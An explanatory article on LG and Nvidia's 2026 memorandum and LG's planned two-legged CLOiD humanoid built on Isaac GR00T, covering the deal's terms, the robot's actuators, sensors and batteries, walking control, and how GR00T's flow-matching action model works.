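# LG's Humanoid Robot Built on Nvidia's Isaac GR00T

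## What LG and Nvidia announced

LG is a South Korean group of companies that makes televisions, home appliances, batteries and car parts. Nvidia is an American company whose processors train and run much of the world's artificial intelligence. On 13 August 2026 the two signed a memorandum of understanding at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California. The next day LG (2026) announced that it was developing a two-legged humanoid robot with Isaac GR00T, Nvidia's family of open robot foundation models. LG aims to show the robot to the public in the first quarter of 2027.

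A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with a head, a torso and two arms, but it doesn't need legs. LG already has a wheeled humanoid called CLOiD, which has two arms and five-fingered hands. LG introduced it as a home robot in January at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas (LG Electronics, 2026).

The two-legged robot is one item in the memorandum, which covers robots, vehicles and what Nvidia calls AI factories, meaning data centers for training and running AI models. In its full announcement, LG (2026) made the following promises.

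| What LG promised | Date | LG's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of wheeled CLOiD on a washing machine production line in Tennessee | Within 2026 | "will deploy" |
| Public unveiling of a two-legged humanoid robot | First quarter of 2027 | "targeting" |
| First AI factory site, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform | First half of 2027 | "plans to build" |
| 80-megawatt AI factory in Cheonan, South Korea | By the first half of 2028 | "plans to construct" |
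| Computing platform for cars, on Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion | None | "plans to develop" |

LG wrote "will" for only one of its dated promises, the Tennessee trials. The Next Web's *LG's humanoid robot arrives in 2027, running Nvidia's Isaac GR00T* (2026) pointed out that these trials, which involve the wheeled robot, are the only robot work LG scheduled for 2026. All five promises are LG's own. LG named an Nvidia product for most of them but gave no date by which Nvidia has to deliver anything.

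### Robot models, robot data and two kinds of factory

Industrial robots have traditionally repeated movements that an engineer programmed in advance. This works for welding the same seam on every car body, but it fails when parts arrive at odd angles or someone has left a towel on the floor. A robot foundation model is a large neural network meant to overcome this limitation. Developers train it on many tasks and many robots, hoping it will cope with situations nobody programmed and then adapt to a particular robot and job.

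Adapting a ready-made model to CLOiD takes work because the model has been trained on examples recorded mostly on other robots, with different hands and cameras. CLOiD's trials in Tennessee include carrying the top panels of washing machines, according to Nam (2026), in *LG to unveil bipedal humanoid robot at CES 2027*. To get the model to carry a panel with CLOiD's hands, engineers would train it further on a smaller set of examples from CLOiD itself, which developers call post-training.

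Many such examples come from teleoperation. A person steers the robot by remote control, lifts the panel and sets it down, while the robot records its camera images and the positions of its joints. An hour of this yields at most an hour of examples, so the data are slow and expensive to collect. (Companies also use teleoperation to run robots at public demonstrations, which is a different matter from training them.)

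Training robots in simulation is cheaper than training them in the real world. Developers build a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings, with gravity, friction and contact, and let many copies practice at once without damaging any hardware when they fall. But simulated friction and contact never quite match the real thing, so a skill that works in simulation can still fail on a real robot. LG can train and test its home robots in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, Nvidia's simulation software, before deploying them.

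Two of LG's projects have confusingly similar names. The Data Factory is a building in Seoul's Yangjae district where robots practice household and factory tasks to produce training data. The AI factory in Cheonan is a data center for training and running AI models. LG wants to use the data from Yangjae to improve its own robot foundation model, and it lists work on such models as one purpose of the Cheonan site.

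### What the memorandum commits the companies to

A memorandum of understanding records in writing what the parties intend to do together. Companies usually sign one before they have settled prices, quantities and liability, and they usually word it so that neither side can sue the other for failing to go ahead. Some clauses are often binding, most commonly those on confidentiality, and others may set out who pays for preparatory work or which country's law applies. A court would look at the wording, not the document's title, to decide what is binding. LG published a summary of the memorandum but not its clauses, so how far it binds the parties is unknown.

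LG described the signing as a move "from strategic blueprints into full execution", but the figures it gave do not yet support that description. It gave no sum of money, number of robots or order volume for processors. The only project whose size it stated is the Cheonan data center, at 80 megawatts. A firm supply contract would normally fix quantities and prices, and a company that had signed one would have some reason to mention it.

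The memorandum's loose form matters less for the robot than for the data centers. GR00T is an open model family, and Nvidia was already offering one version, GR00T N1.7, with a commercial license in March 2026, so LG could probably keep using it if the memorandum lapsed. For the robot, the memorandum mainly adds an agreement by LG and Nvidia to run a joint task force of technical and business experts, who are to work on research, trials at LG's sites and bringing products to market. An 80-megawatt data center, by contrast, requires an order for processors, and nobody has announced one.

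Nvidia, too, qualified its promises. When NVIDIA (2026) presented its robot models in March, it closed by saying that its descriptions of coming products were not a "commitment, promise, or legal obligation" and that it would offer many of them on a "when-and-if-available basis". Listed American companies routinely add such language, and it is no sign of trouble, but that announcement would give LG little basis for complaint if Nvidia were late.

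### From March to December 2026

At its developer conference on 16 March, five months before the memorandum, Nvidia listed LG Electronics, AGIBOT, Humanoid, NEURA Robotics and Noble Machines as "adopting" the GR00T N models to speed up the industrial use of their humanoids.

On 8 June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met LG's chairman, Koo Kwang-mo, at the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *LG and NVIDIA Strengthen Next-Generation AI Alliance by Uniting 'One LG' Capabilities* covered the companies' agreement from LG's side. In its own account, Nvidia wrote that LG Electronics was "exploring" GR00T for its home robots and for modular robots, a weaker word than Nvidia had used in March. The factory robots may have been further along than the home robots, or Nvidia may have counted early experiments as adoption. Either way, March is too early a date for a firm decision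 by LG to build on GR00T. The first plain statement that LG was developing a particular robot with it came in August.

Nvidia also wrote in June that the two companies planned to develop "reference robots" together, designs that would add LG's machines to the robots that work with GR00T. LG did not repeat this plan in its August announcement, where "reference" describes data center sites.

In July LG Electronics set up a Robotics Business Center, which oversees robotics across the company and reports directly to chief executive Lyu Jae-cheol. The signing in Santa Clara followed. *LG to unveil Nvidia-powered humanoid robot in Q1 next year* (Nam, 2026) named Koo and Huang as the signatories, while LG wrote only that they attended. The heads of LG Electronics, the telecommunications company LG Uplus and the IT services company LG CNS also attended. Four days later, senior Nvidia officials were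 in Seoul to look over the Data Factory, which was still under construction. LG Electronics (2026) presented the return visit as a sign that both sides meant to move fast.

By late autumn LG Electronics had also told analysts that it would open a robotics research hub in Santa Clara, where Nvidia is based, by the end of November. It named manufacturing and research as likely sources of early demand for humanoids. In January, by contrast, it had presented CLOiD as a robot for housework. Under the August plan, the robot will go to a factory first, and LG will extend its use to other plants, homes and commercial spaces depending on the results.

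On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the news the same day. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive while the board looks for a permanent one. Harvey C. Jones, the new chair of the board, said he expected "customer commitments and product roadmap to continue without interruption".

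Nvidia did not mention LG in that announcement, and there is no visible effect on the robot so far. LG Electronics still sent out the invitation to its January event nineteen days later. But an agreement without firm obligations depends more on the people who made it than a contract does, and Koo and Huang had met in person, in Seoul in June and in Santa Clara in August. If the memorandum is typical, a permanent successor could drop parts of it with little legal consequence. The data center plans seem more likely to be dropped than the robot, for the reasons given above.

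### Which LG company does what

"LG" in the August announcement means LG Corp, the holding company that Koo chairs. The group's operating companies, rather than LG Corp itself, make the robots, and each has its own management. LG's slogan for getting them to work together is "One LG".

LG Electronics has the largest share of the work. It makes CLOiD, owns the washing machine plant in Tennessee and runs the Data Factory. It will also supply the two-legged robot's actuators, the motor units that move the joints. LG Innotek, which makes optical and electronic components, will supply sensors, and it trains robotic hands in a space at the Data Factory. LG Energy Solution will supply the batteries. LG CNS contributes PhysicalWorks, a software platform for robot data that will support collecting data on site, generating synthetic data, training robots and checking the results.

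Nvidia provides the robot's computing and much of its software. Besides GR00T, LG named Jetson Thor, a computer inside the robot, and Halos for Robotics, a safety system that covers hardware, software and testing. The usual shorthand, an Nvidia brain in an LG body, is therefore roughly right for now, but that may change. LG said that it would actively use GR00T while continuing to develop its own model, and that the data and factory experience from the joint work would strengthen its own model.

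The data center plans involve some of the same companies. LG Electronics is to provide the cooling, LG Energy Solution the batteries, and LG Uplus its experience of running such sites. Nam also mentioned power equipment from LS Group, a separate Korean group. The companies are to fit these parts around DSX, Nvidia's reference design for AI data centers. LG hopes to sell the combination afterwards as a finished package to large technology companies abroad, which helps explain why its first site is a "reference" site, meant to be shown to customers as well as used.

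The vehicle part is the least definite of the three. DRIVE Hyperion is Nvidia's reference design for the sensors, computer and software in self-driving cars. LG plans to develop a powerful car computer based on it, add its own entertainment and vehicle software, and sell the result to carmakers. LG's car business has so far centered on infotainment, the screens and media systems in the cabin, and the project is meant to expand it into automated driving. The plan goes back at least to June, when Nvidia described LG Electronics as aligning its driver-assistance systems with DRIVE Hyperion. The August memorandum turned that into a product to develop, but LG named no carmaker as a customer and gave no launch date. Nothing LG announced connects the car computer to the robot except Nvidia's involvement.

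### Whether the August robot is the two-legged CLOiD

In its August announcement, LG Corp used the name "LG CLOiD" only for the wheeled machine bound for Tennessee and called its two-legged robot a "next-generation bipedal humanoid". LG Electronics (2026) gave the two-legged robot the CLOiD name on 1 December, when it promised the "First Reveal of Bipedal LG CLOiD" in the subtitle of its invitation to CES 2027. Gangwar (2026) reported in *LG is bringing a two-legged CLOiD robot to CES 2027* that the event is on 5 January, a day before LG's exhibition opens.

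LG Electronics' subtitle gives the January robot's name but does not confirm that it is the robot LG Corp described in August. That they are the same machine is an inference, though a good deal of evidence supports it. The date falls in the first quarter of 2027, as LG Corp promised. LG Electronics is the company in the group that builds humanoids, and it would be odd for it to develop two unrelated walking robots for the same season. The closest to a direct link is Nam's December report, which lists Jetson Thor, Isaac GR00T and Cosmos (Nvidia's software for generating synthetic data) as technology that CLOiD uses.

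But that sentence is about CLOiD in general, and Nam also noted that LG Electronics had disclosed no details of the version with legs. *LG전자, CES서 두 발로 걷는 '클로이드' 첫 공개* (박, 2026), a report on the invitation in the Korean outlet iNews24, described a picture of CLOiD standing on two legs and did not mention Nvidia. There may also be more than one robot. Nam's unnamed sources spoke of three versions in different sizes, and the first quarter runs to the end of March, so LG could show one machine in January and another later.

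The two-legged CLOiD is very likely the humanoid LG promised in August, arriving early and under a familiar name. But LG Electronics has not said what is inside the robot it is bringing to Las Vegas, so we can't be sure it uses the components listed in August, which included Jetson Thor, Halos, and actuators, sensors and batteries from LG's own companies.

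## Building a body that can walk

LG Electronics has shown only the wheeled CLOiD at work so far, and a two-legged version would probably share much of its upper body. When LG Electronics (2026) introduced CLOiD in January, it described the hardware as follows.

| Part | Wheeled CLOiD |
|---|---|
| Arms | Two, with seven degrees of freedom each |
| Hands | Five fingers each, moving independently |
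| Torso | Tilts to change height, so the robot can pick things up from knee level and above |
| Base | Wheels, with self-driving technology from LG's robot vacuums and its Q9 home hub |
| Head | Processor, display, speaker, cameras and other sensors |

A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving, usually provided by one powered joint. With six, an arm can bring its hand to any position and angle within reach. The seventh lets the robot move its elbow around an obstacle while the hand stays where it is.

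LG Electronics did not give the height, weight, driving speed, lifting capacity or running time, which a factory engineer would want to know. It has disclosed no specifications for the two-legged CLOiD, not even the number of joints. Nam's sources expected more dexterous hands as well as the three sizes, but little other information is available so far.

### Wheels or legs

LG Electronics chose wheels in January for stability, safety and cost. It said a low center of gravity makes the robot less likely to tip over if a child or pet bumps into it.

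A robot at rest stays upright as long as its center of mass is above the area that its wheels or feet enclose. A wheeled base can be broad and hold heavy parts close to the floor. A walking robot stands on one foot for much of each step, with most of its weight about a meter up, and for part of the step its center of mass isn't above that foot. The robot is then falling and has to put the other foot in the right place to catch itself.

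Legs also use more energy. A wheeled robot at a workbench can lock its wheels and use no energy to stay upright, while a two-legged robot standing with bent knees has to keep current flowing through its leg motors. Legs cost more too, because a walking robot typically has about six powered joints in each leg, which means a dozen actuators in place of a few wheel motors. If the power fails, a wheeled robot stops where it is, while a two-legged one collapses and may fall on someone.

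The main argument for legs is that they let a robot go more places. Thresholds and stairs stop or hinder wheeled robots, as 박 noted when LG sent out its invitation. In a house with the washing machine downstairs and the bedrooms upstairs, a wheeled robot can fold the laundry but can't put it away. Legs might also help a robot pick things up from the floor. The wheeled CLOiD can't pick up a sock because it reaches only to knee level. A robot that can squat might manage it, though LG has not promised that its robot will.

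These advantages matter less in a factory, where floors are mostly flat and people have already cleared routes for carts and forklifts. Yet LG Electronics expects early demand for humanoids to come from manufacturing and research. Researchers may want legs because they study walking, but a factory manager would need a reason to pay for them. LG Energy Solution's *Humanoid robots are changing everyday life* (2026) lists a middle option, hybrids that combine wheels with legs. LG has not explained why it went straight to two legs.

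### Actuators

An actuator is a powered joint in a single unit. It contains a motor, which produces torque, or turning force, measured in newton-meters (N·m); a drive, which controls the electric current to the motor; and a reducer, a set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the torque. Most actuators also contain sensors that measure the angle of the joint. LG Electronics is developing its own actuators under the brand name AXIUM, which it introduced alongside CLOiD.

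Robots need the reducer because small electric motors spin fast with little torque, while joints must turn slowly with a lot of it. A motor that produces 5 N·m can deliver nearly 150 N·m through a 30-to-1 reducer, at a thirtieth of the speed. But the gearing also multiplies the motor's effective inertia at the joint by the square of the ratio, or 900 in this case. When the foot hits the ground, a highly geared knee hardly gives way, and the gear teeth take the shock. Designers of walking robots therefore often choose a larger motor with less gearing for the legs.

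The torque a humanoid's knee must supply depends partly on the robot's weight. LG has not published its robot's weight, so this illustration uses Atlas, a humanoid from the American company Boston Dynamics that weighs about 90 kg. Gravity pulls on it with a force of 90 × 9.8, or about 880 newtons. If the robot stands on one leg with its knee bent so that the line of this force passes 15 cm behind the joint, the knee must supply a torque (force times lever arm) of 880 × 0.15, or about 132 N·m. This is roughly the torque a mechanic uses to tighten the wheel nuts on a car.

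Atlas can carry 30 kg continuously, according to 최 (2026) in *삼성·현대차, 배터리 협력에 이어⋯다음 단계는 '로봇' 주목*. With that load centered over the body, the same knee has to hold about 176 N·m. This estimate is slightly high because it includes the weight of the shin and foot, which the knee doesn't carry. But it covers only standing still, and landing from a step or climbing a stair takes more torque.

Reports describe three versions of the robot, and different sizes would probably need different leg actuators. A robot 20% taller with the same proportions and materials would weigh 73% more and have lever arms 20% longer, so its knees would need about twice the torque. LG Electronics has argued that its modular designs are suited to producing varied actuators, since an advanced robot needs dozens of types.

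Heat is another difficulty. A motor draws current even when holding a joint still, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque from the same motor produces about four times the heat. Jeon Hye-jeong, a researcher at LG Electronics, told a seminar at South Korea's National Assembly in September that a robot needs thin actuators in its wrists and larger ones in its legs, and that getting rid of heat is very important. 권 (2026), in *LG전자 "로봇, 다음 먹거리로 고민"…'원 LG'로 클로이드 키운다*, reported that LG encountered the heat problem when CLOiD repeatedly folded towels at CES. Towels weigh very little, so the arms were mostly lifting their own weight, whereas knees have to carry the whole robot.

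LG argues for its actuators mainly from its experience with appliances. The company makes more than 40 million high-performance motors a year, according to 박 (2026), in *LG·엔비디아 휴머노이드 내년 1분기 출격…美공장에 투입*. This is good evidence that LG can wind coils, buy magnets and bearings, and build drive electronics cheaply and with few defects. That could be an advantage if LG ever sells robots in large numbers, because actuators make up a substantial share of a humanoid's cost.

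But the number is little evidence of whether the knees will work. A washing machine motor mainly has to spin, and it sits in a heavy cabinet on the floor, where a few hundred extra grams do no harm. A knee motor reverses direction at every step, takes a shock each time the foot lands, and adds to the weight the robot has to move. LG is also known for washing machines whose motors drive the drum directly, without gears, so it has probably learned less about reducers than about motors from making appliances. To judge an AXIUM actuator, one would need its weight, its peak and continuous torque, its temperature under load, and the number of steps it survives. LG Electronics gave none of these figures when it introduced the brand.

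Production is still at an early stage. In July, LG Electronics told investors that it had finished a pilot line at its factory in Changwon, South Korea. *LG전자, 로봇 액추에이터 파일럿 라인 구축…"2030년 실적 기여 목표"* (진, 2026) reported that the line was making the first actuators for LG's own humanoid while engineers checked their quality and whether the design was suitable for mass production. LG said its move to full production would depend on how clearly it could see orders coming. By September, it was planning to have a mass-production system ready within the year, according to *LG전자, 로봇 액추에이터 수주전···내달 빅테크와 공급 협의* (이, 2026).

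Orders from outside customers would be a useful test of LG's actuators, because a robot maker will measure joints before buying them. At the IFA trade show in Berlin in September, Baek Seung-tae, who runs LG's home appliance division, told reporters that LG was seeking actuator orders from several large technology companies and hoped to announce one soon. He named no customer in the account in *'세탁기 모터'가 로봇 관절로···LG전자, 액추에이터로 첫 승부* (고, 2026). In late November, LG was still preparing to enter the global market for robot parts in 2027, according to *LG Electronics, Korean robot-makers team up to standardize actuators* (Moon, 2026).

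Moon also reported that LG, HD Hyundai Robotics, Doosan Robotics and Yujin Robot have agreed to develop components around KS B 7331, a South Korean standard from September that sets out how to describe an actuator's performance, functions and interfaces. Buyers could then compare the companies' data sheets line by line, although an AXIUM knee would not necessarily fit into a Doosan robot.

### Sensors and hands

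A walking robot needs to sense its own body at least as much as its surroundings. Sensors in the joints measure the angle of each joint. An inertial measurement unit, similar to the motion sensor in a phone, measures how the body is tilting, turning and accelerating. Many robots also estimate the force on each foot. With these signals alone, a robot can walk across a level floor in the dark, but it needs cameras to find stairs or an object to fetch, such as a washing machine panel.

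LG Innotek, which is to supply the sensors, is strongest in cameras. It began making camera modules for a North American humanoid company at its plant in Paju, north of Seoul, and the order runs to tens of thousands of units. Each of that company's robots reportedly carries five to eight of the modules, in places such as the head and hands (권, 2026, *LG이노텍, 파주서 휴머노이드 '눈' 양산…피지컬 AI 공략*). An order from an outside customer is stronger evidence than LG has for its actuators, but it doesn't show which cameras the two-legged CLOiD will have.

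In October LG Innotek showed a 3-megapixel camera module and a system that combines several sensors at an Nvidia event in Berlin. Both use Nvidia's Holoscan Sensor Bridge, which sends sensor data to the AI computer without passing it through the central processor, so the robot can react sooner. *LG이노텍, 엔비디아와 로봇용 센싱 솔루션 개발…내년 차세대 기술 공개* (권, 2026) reported that the two companies plan to extend the work to vision and hands for humanoids and to show results at CES and at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2027. Some of these parts may therefore appear in January, in the robot or beside it.

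Touch sensing is less advanced. In July, LG Innotek agreed with the Japanese component maker TDK to develop vision and touch sensors for humanoids (Nam, 2026, *LG Innotek, TDK partner on physical AI sensing*). The vision module is to include motion, position and sound sensors, and the partners aim to start selling products in 2027 (고, 2026, *LG이노텍, TDK와 로봇 '눈·피부' 만든다···센싱 사업 확대*). A robot that appears on 5 January could carry prototypes of these sensors at best.

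A robot's hands need a sense of touch because the fingers hide what they are holding. A camera can find the edge of a towel, but once the hand closes, the robot has to feel whether the cloth is slipping. Cloth also changes shape depending on where and how hard the robot grips it. Jeon said LG gave CLOiD five fingers because detailed housework calls for a hand like a person's, and that LG Electronics and LG Innotek were developing a hand that can sense touch.

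At the same seminar, Lee Yun-haeng, who heads the touch-sensor company Aidin Robotics, called hands and their sense of touch the missing piece in humanoids. He argued that folding laundry is harder for a robot than running, although people find it easier. Lee has a commercial interest in the claim, but it fits LG's own experience with towels. If he is right, LG could give CLOiD good legs in January and still be far from a robot that does the housework.

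### Batteries

LG Energy Solution supplies the cylindrical cells in the wheeled CLOiD and displayed the robot at a battery trade show in Seoul in March. Powering a robot with legs is harder. An electric car has room for its battery under the floor, but the company says most humanoids have only a small space in the torso. The cells in that space have to store a lot of energy and release it quickly, because walking and lifting draw power in bursts.

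Those two aims conflict, so the company offers different cells of the same size, 21 mm across and 70 mm long. M58 stores the most energy and suits long, steady work. H52A is for short bursts, with a maximum discharge rate of 8C, fast enough to drain it in seven and a half minutes. H51 lies between the two. LG has not announced which cell the two-legged robot will use.

Running time is stored energy divided by average power. Atlas's battery, for example, holds roughly 3.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh), according to weirdquery's *Beaten by China in EV batteries, Korea finds an edge in humanoids* (2026), a blog post. The robot runs for up to four hours on ordinary work, as 최 reported, and for about two when it repeatedly moves heavy objects.

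- Ordinary work: 3.7 kWh ÷ 4 hours = 0.925 kW of average power
- Heavy work: 3.7 kWh ÷ 2 hours = 1.85 kW

Tesla's Optimus humanoid has a smaller battery of about 2.3 kWh. If LG's robot had one that size and drew as much power as Atlas does on ordinary work, it would run for about two and a half hours, within the two to four hours that LG Energy Solution gives as typical for humanoids. An eight-hour shift at the same power would take 7.4 kWh, or two full Atlas batteries. Fitting a bigger battery is a poor solution because the knees have to carry the extra weight, which uses more energy.

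Changing batteries is the more practical way to get through a shift. Atlas takes about an hour and a half to charge but can swap its own battery, which cuts the interruption to about three minutes. The owner needs spare batteries and somewhere to charge them. LG Energy Solution is also developing packs that can be changed without switching the robot off, as well as packs that sit in a cooling liquid. In September, though, Jeon said the two companies were still working on questions including where to put the battery and how to charge or replace it.

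### How a robot learns to walk

LG has not described how its robot will control its legs. Many recent humanoids control theirs with a small neural network, usually called a policy, which developers train by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. They train it in simulation, for instance in Nvidia's Isaac Lab, because the robot falls thousands of times while learning to walk.

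Many times a second, the policy receives the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body and a command such as "walk forward at half a meter per second", and outputs a target angle for every joint. The simulator computes what happens next. It awards points for following the command and staying upright, and deducts them for wasted energy, jerky movements and falls. The training program then adjusts the policy to make movements that earned more points more likely.

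A robot whose policy was trained in an idealized simulation with fixed physics tends to fall over in the real world. Developers therefore vary the physics from one virtual robot to the next. They make the floor slippery for one, add two kilos to the torso of another, weaken motors, delay sensor readings and occasionally shove the robots. The policy can't rely on any exact value, so it has to learn to walk across the whole range of conditions. If the real robot and floor fall within that range, the skill usually carries over. Accurate measurements of its own actuators are valuable to LG because developers need them to choose a sensible range.

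The target angles don't move the joints directly. A simpler controller turns each one into a torque, often with this formula:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

With a stiffness of 200 N·m per radian, a motionless knee that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from its target gets 20 N·m of torque. To hold the 132 N·m from the Atlas example, the policy would have to set a target 0.66 radians (38 degrees) beyond the knee's actual position. The target therefore serves more to set the joint's torque than its position. Policies commonly send new targets about 50 times a second, while the lower-level controller updates the torque hundreds or thousands of times a second.

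In November 2025 Zhengyi Luo and colleagues at Nvidia published SONIC, a whole-body controller that moves the arms, torso and legs together. They trained one policy to copy recorded human movements instead of writing a separate scoring rule for each skill. They used about 700 hours of recordings, or more than 100 million frames, and enlarged the neural network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters, its adjustable numbers. Training took about 9,000 hours of graphics processor time. The policy tracked movements better as the team added data and computing, and it could follow movements that were not in its training data. It also accepted commands from different sources, including a person wearing virtual reality equipment and a vision-language-action model, the same type of model as GR00T N1.7.

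SONIC would save LG some work, but LG couldn't simply copy it onto CLOiD. The team demonstrated it on the G1, a robot from the Chinese company Unitree that weighs only about 35 kg. Because such a policy is fitted to one body's weight, proportions and motors, LG would need to retrain it on a virtual model of CLOiD. Agility Robotics has already taken Nvidia's tools from simulation to paid work. It trained a whole-body control model for its two-legged robot Digit in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, and Digit works for the logistics company GXO and the parts maker Schaeffler, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026).

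### Jetson Thor and the time to react

LG plans to put Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer inside the robot to run both the walking policy and the much larger model that determines what the robot does. Nvidia sells Jetson Thor in two main versions.

| | Jetson T5000 | Jetson T4000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power, in trillions of operations a second | 2,070 | 1,200 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 64 GB |
| Power draw | 40 to 130 watts | 40 to 70 watts |

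The computing figures apply to coarse four-bit numbers and to calculations that skip zeros, so real programs get less performance. LG has not announced which version it will use. Either would fit a humanoid's power budget, because 130 watts is about 14% of what Atlas draws during ordinary work. Memory shouldn't be a problem either, since a 3-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 GB at two bytes per parameter.

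Speed is a tighter limit. If the large model needs a tenth of a second for each prediction, that is fast enough for an arm reaching for a washing machine panel. At 25 cm a second, the hand moves only 2.5 cm in that time, and the panel stays still. The model also plans a short run of movements at once (an action chunk), so the arm can keep moving until the next prediction arrives. If the prediction is late, the arm can wait.

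A robot that has just been bumped can't wait. Suppose someone knocks a two-legged robot from behind, so that its body starts to move forward at 0.3 meters per second with its center of mass one meter above the floor. To stop, it has to put its weight on a particular spot on the floor, which engineers call the capture point. This spot lies ahead of the body by the speed times the square root of height over gravity:

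0.3 × √(1 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.096 meters, or 9.6 cm

If the toes reach 12 cm ahead of the ankle, the robot can still avoid falling by pressing them down. But until it reacts, the capture point moves away faster and faster.

| Time before the robot reacts | Capture point, ahead of the ankle | Pressing the toes down is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 10.2 cm | Yes |
| 0.1 seconds | 13.1 cm | No |
| 0.2 seconds | 17.9 cm | No |

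A policy that runs 50 times a second reacts to a bump within about 0.02 seconds. The large model takes at least 0.1 seconds, and closer to 0.2 if the bump comes just after it has taken in a camera image, because it must finish one prediction before starting the next. By then the robot has to take a step. A step lasts perhaps 0.4 seconds, in which the large model could correct the movement about four times and the small policy 20 times.

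These numbers come from a simplified model that treats the robot as a single weight on a stiff, massless leg, whereas a real robot can also swing its arms or bend at the hips to keep its balance. They still help explain why developers put a fast policy underneath the slow model. The slow model can plan to walk to the panel and pick it up, while the fast policy keeps the robot on its feet. LG's announcement that it is building the robot with Isaac GR00T is therefore little evidence of how well the robot will walk, which depends mainly on LG's actuators and on a walking controller that LG has yet to describe.

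## How the GR00T N models turn images and instructions into movement

GR00T would be the slow model above the walking policy. Versions N1 to N1.7 are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the towel in the basket" and output the robot's movements. *GR00T N1* (Bjorck, Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) described the original design, and Nvidia has kept its main parts since.

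### From an instruction to an action chunk

N1 combines two main neural networks. A vision-language model with 1.34 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction, and a diffusion transformer produces the movement. The diffusion transformer and a few small supporting networks have another 0.9 billion parameters. Nvidia calls the vision-language model System 2 and the diffusion transformer System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow and fast thinking.

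1. The software shrinks the camera image to 224 by 224 pixels and converts it into 64 tokens, lists of numbers that each describe part of the picture. It also splits the instruction into word tokens.
2. The vision-language model processes the image and word tokens together. It has already learned from pictures and text on the internet what towels and baskets look like, and its output relates the words to the scene.
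3. The diffusion transformer takes this output and the current positions of the robot's joints. It starts with random numbers and turns them, in four passes, into an action chunk of 16 successive commands for the whole robot.
4. The robot's controller carries out the commands, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

The diffusion transformer uses the numbers from the vision-language model's 12th layer, partway through the network, instead of a written answer. Bjorck and colleagues found that this was faster than using the last layer and made the robot succeed more often. Some of the transformer's layers compare the 16 commands with one another and with the joint positions. Others use the image and word tokens, which is how the location of the basket affects the path of the arm.

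N1 takes 64 milliseconds to produce a chunk on an L40, a data center processor. Nvidia recorded its own humanoid examples at 20 commands a second, so a 16-command chunk lasts 0.8 seconds at that rate. A robot that carried out the whole chunk before processing a new image could take most of a second to detect that the towel had slipped. Developers can have the robot carry out only the first few commands, but then the model has to run more often.

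They can also request the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the last one. But Shao (2026) pointed out in *One-Step Drifting Action Heads for GR00T N1.7* that the arm keeps moving while the model calculates, so the new chunk may start from a position the arm has already left.

### Flow matching

The method that turns random numbers into commands is called flow matching. In training, the program takes a recorded action chunk A and random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

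A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded action. As τ rises, the mixture changes at the rate A − ε, which is called the velocity. The network V has to predict this velocity from the mixture, the vision-language features φ and the joint state q. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖V(φ, A^τ, q) − (A − ε)‖²

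The program picks τ at random, with low values more likely, where the mixture is mostly noise. The team also trained N1 to locate the object named in the instruction, adding the squared error of the predicted location to the loss.

When the robot is working there is no recorded action to mix in. The program starts with pure noise and follows the predicted velocity in K equal steps:

A^(τ + 1/K) = A^τ + (1/K) × V(φ, A^τ, q)

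Bjorck and colleagues found that four steps were enough on every robot they tried. Suppose the noise for one joint is 0.8 and the right action is 0.2. The velocity is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and each step changes the value by a quarter of that, or −0.15.

| Step | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The N1 paper has a sign error. It gives the training target as ε − A, but its update rule adds the network's output. With that target, the velocity in the example would be +0.6, and the joint would end at 1.4, twice as far from the right action as it started. *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026), which used N1.7, gives the target as A − ε, which fits the update rule. The mistake is almost certainly only in the printed formula, since Nvidia's robots reached for the right things.

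The example is simpler than reality because it has only one right action. Suppose a bottle stands in front of the towel, and half of the recorded examples pass it on the left (+1) and half on the right (−1). A network trained to output the action directly, with the smallest squared error, would output the average, 0, and knock the bottle over. Flow matching avoids this. In such a simple case we can calculate the ideal velocity at any value x, assuming the noise follows a standard bell curve:

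velocity = (tanh(τx ÷ (1 − τ)²) − x) ÷ (1 − τ)

| Starting noise | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| −0.8 | −0.60 | −0.49 | −0.62 | −1.00 |

The value first drifts toward the average and then moves to one side. The starting noise determines which side. A single large step from 0.8 would have landed on 0, where the bottle is.

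Shao replaced N1.7's action network with one that needs only a single step, which cut the time for this part of the calculation from 45 to 5 milliseconds. But on the long tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, success fell from 74.5% to 26.0%. Averaging may help explain the drop, but Shao listed it among several possible causes, and the experiments don't separate them.

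The starting noise can also push a movement in the wrong direction. *Does Initial Noise Induce Directional Bias in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested N1.7 on ten tasks with a real robot, after post-training on 50 examples of each. The robot succeeded in 14 of 50 trials, and in 30 with two corrections to how the model generates actions.

### Adapting the model to another body

A robot arm with a simple gripper might need seven numbers for each command. CLOiD's two arms alone need 14, and its fingers and torso need more. To accommodate these differences, the N models have separate input and output layers for each type of robot. The input layers convert the robot's joint positions into a common format, and the output layers convert the result back into commands for that robot. All the robots share the large networks in between. N1.7 allows up to 132 numbers per command, according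 to Shao, and fills the unused places with padding.

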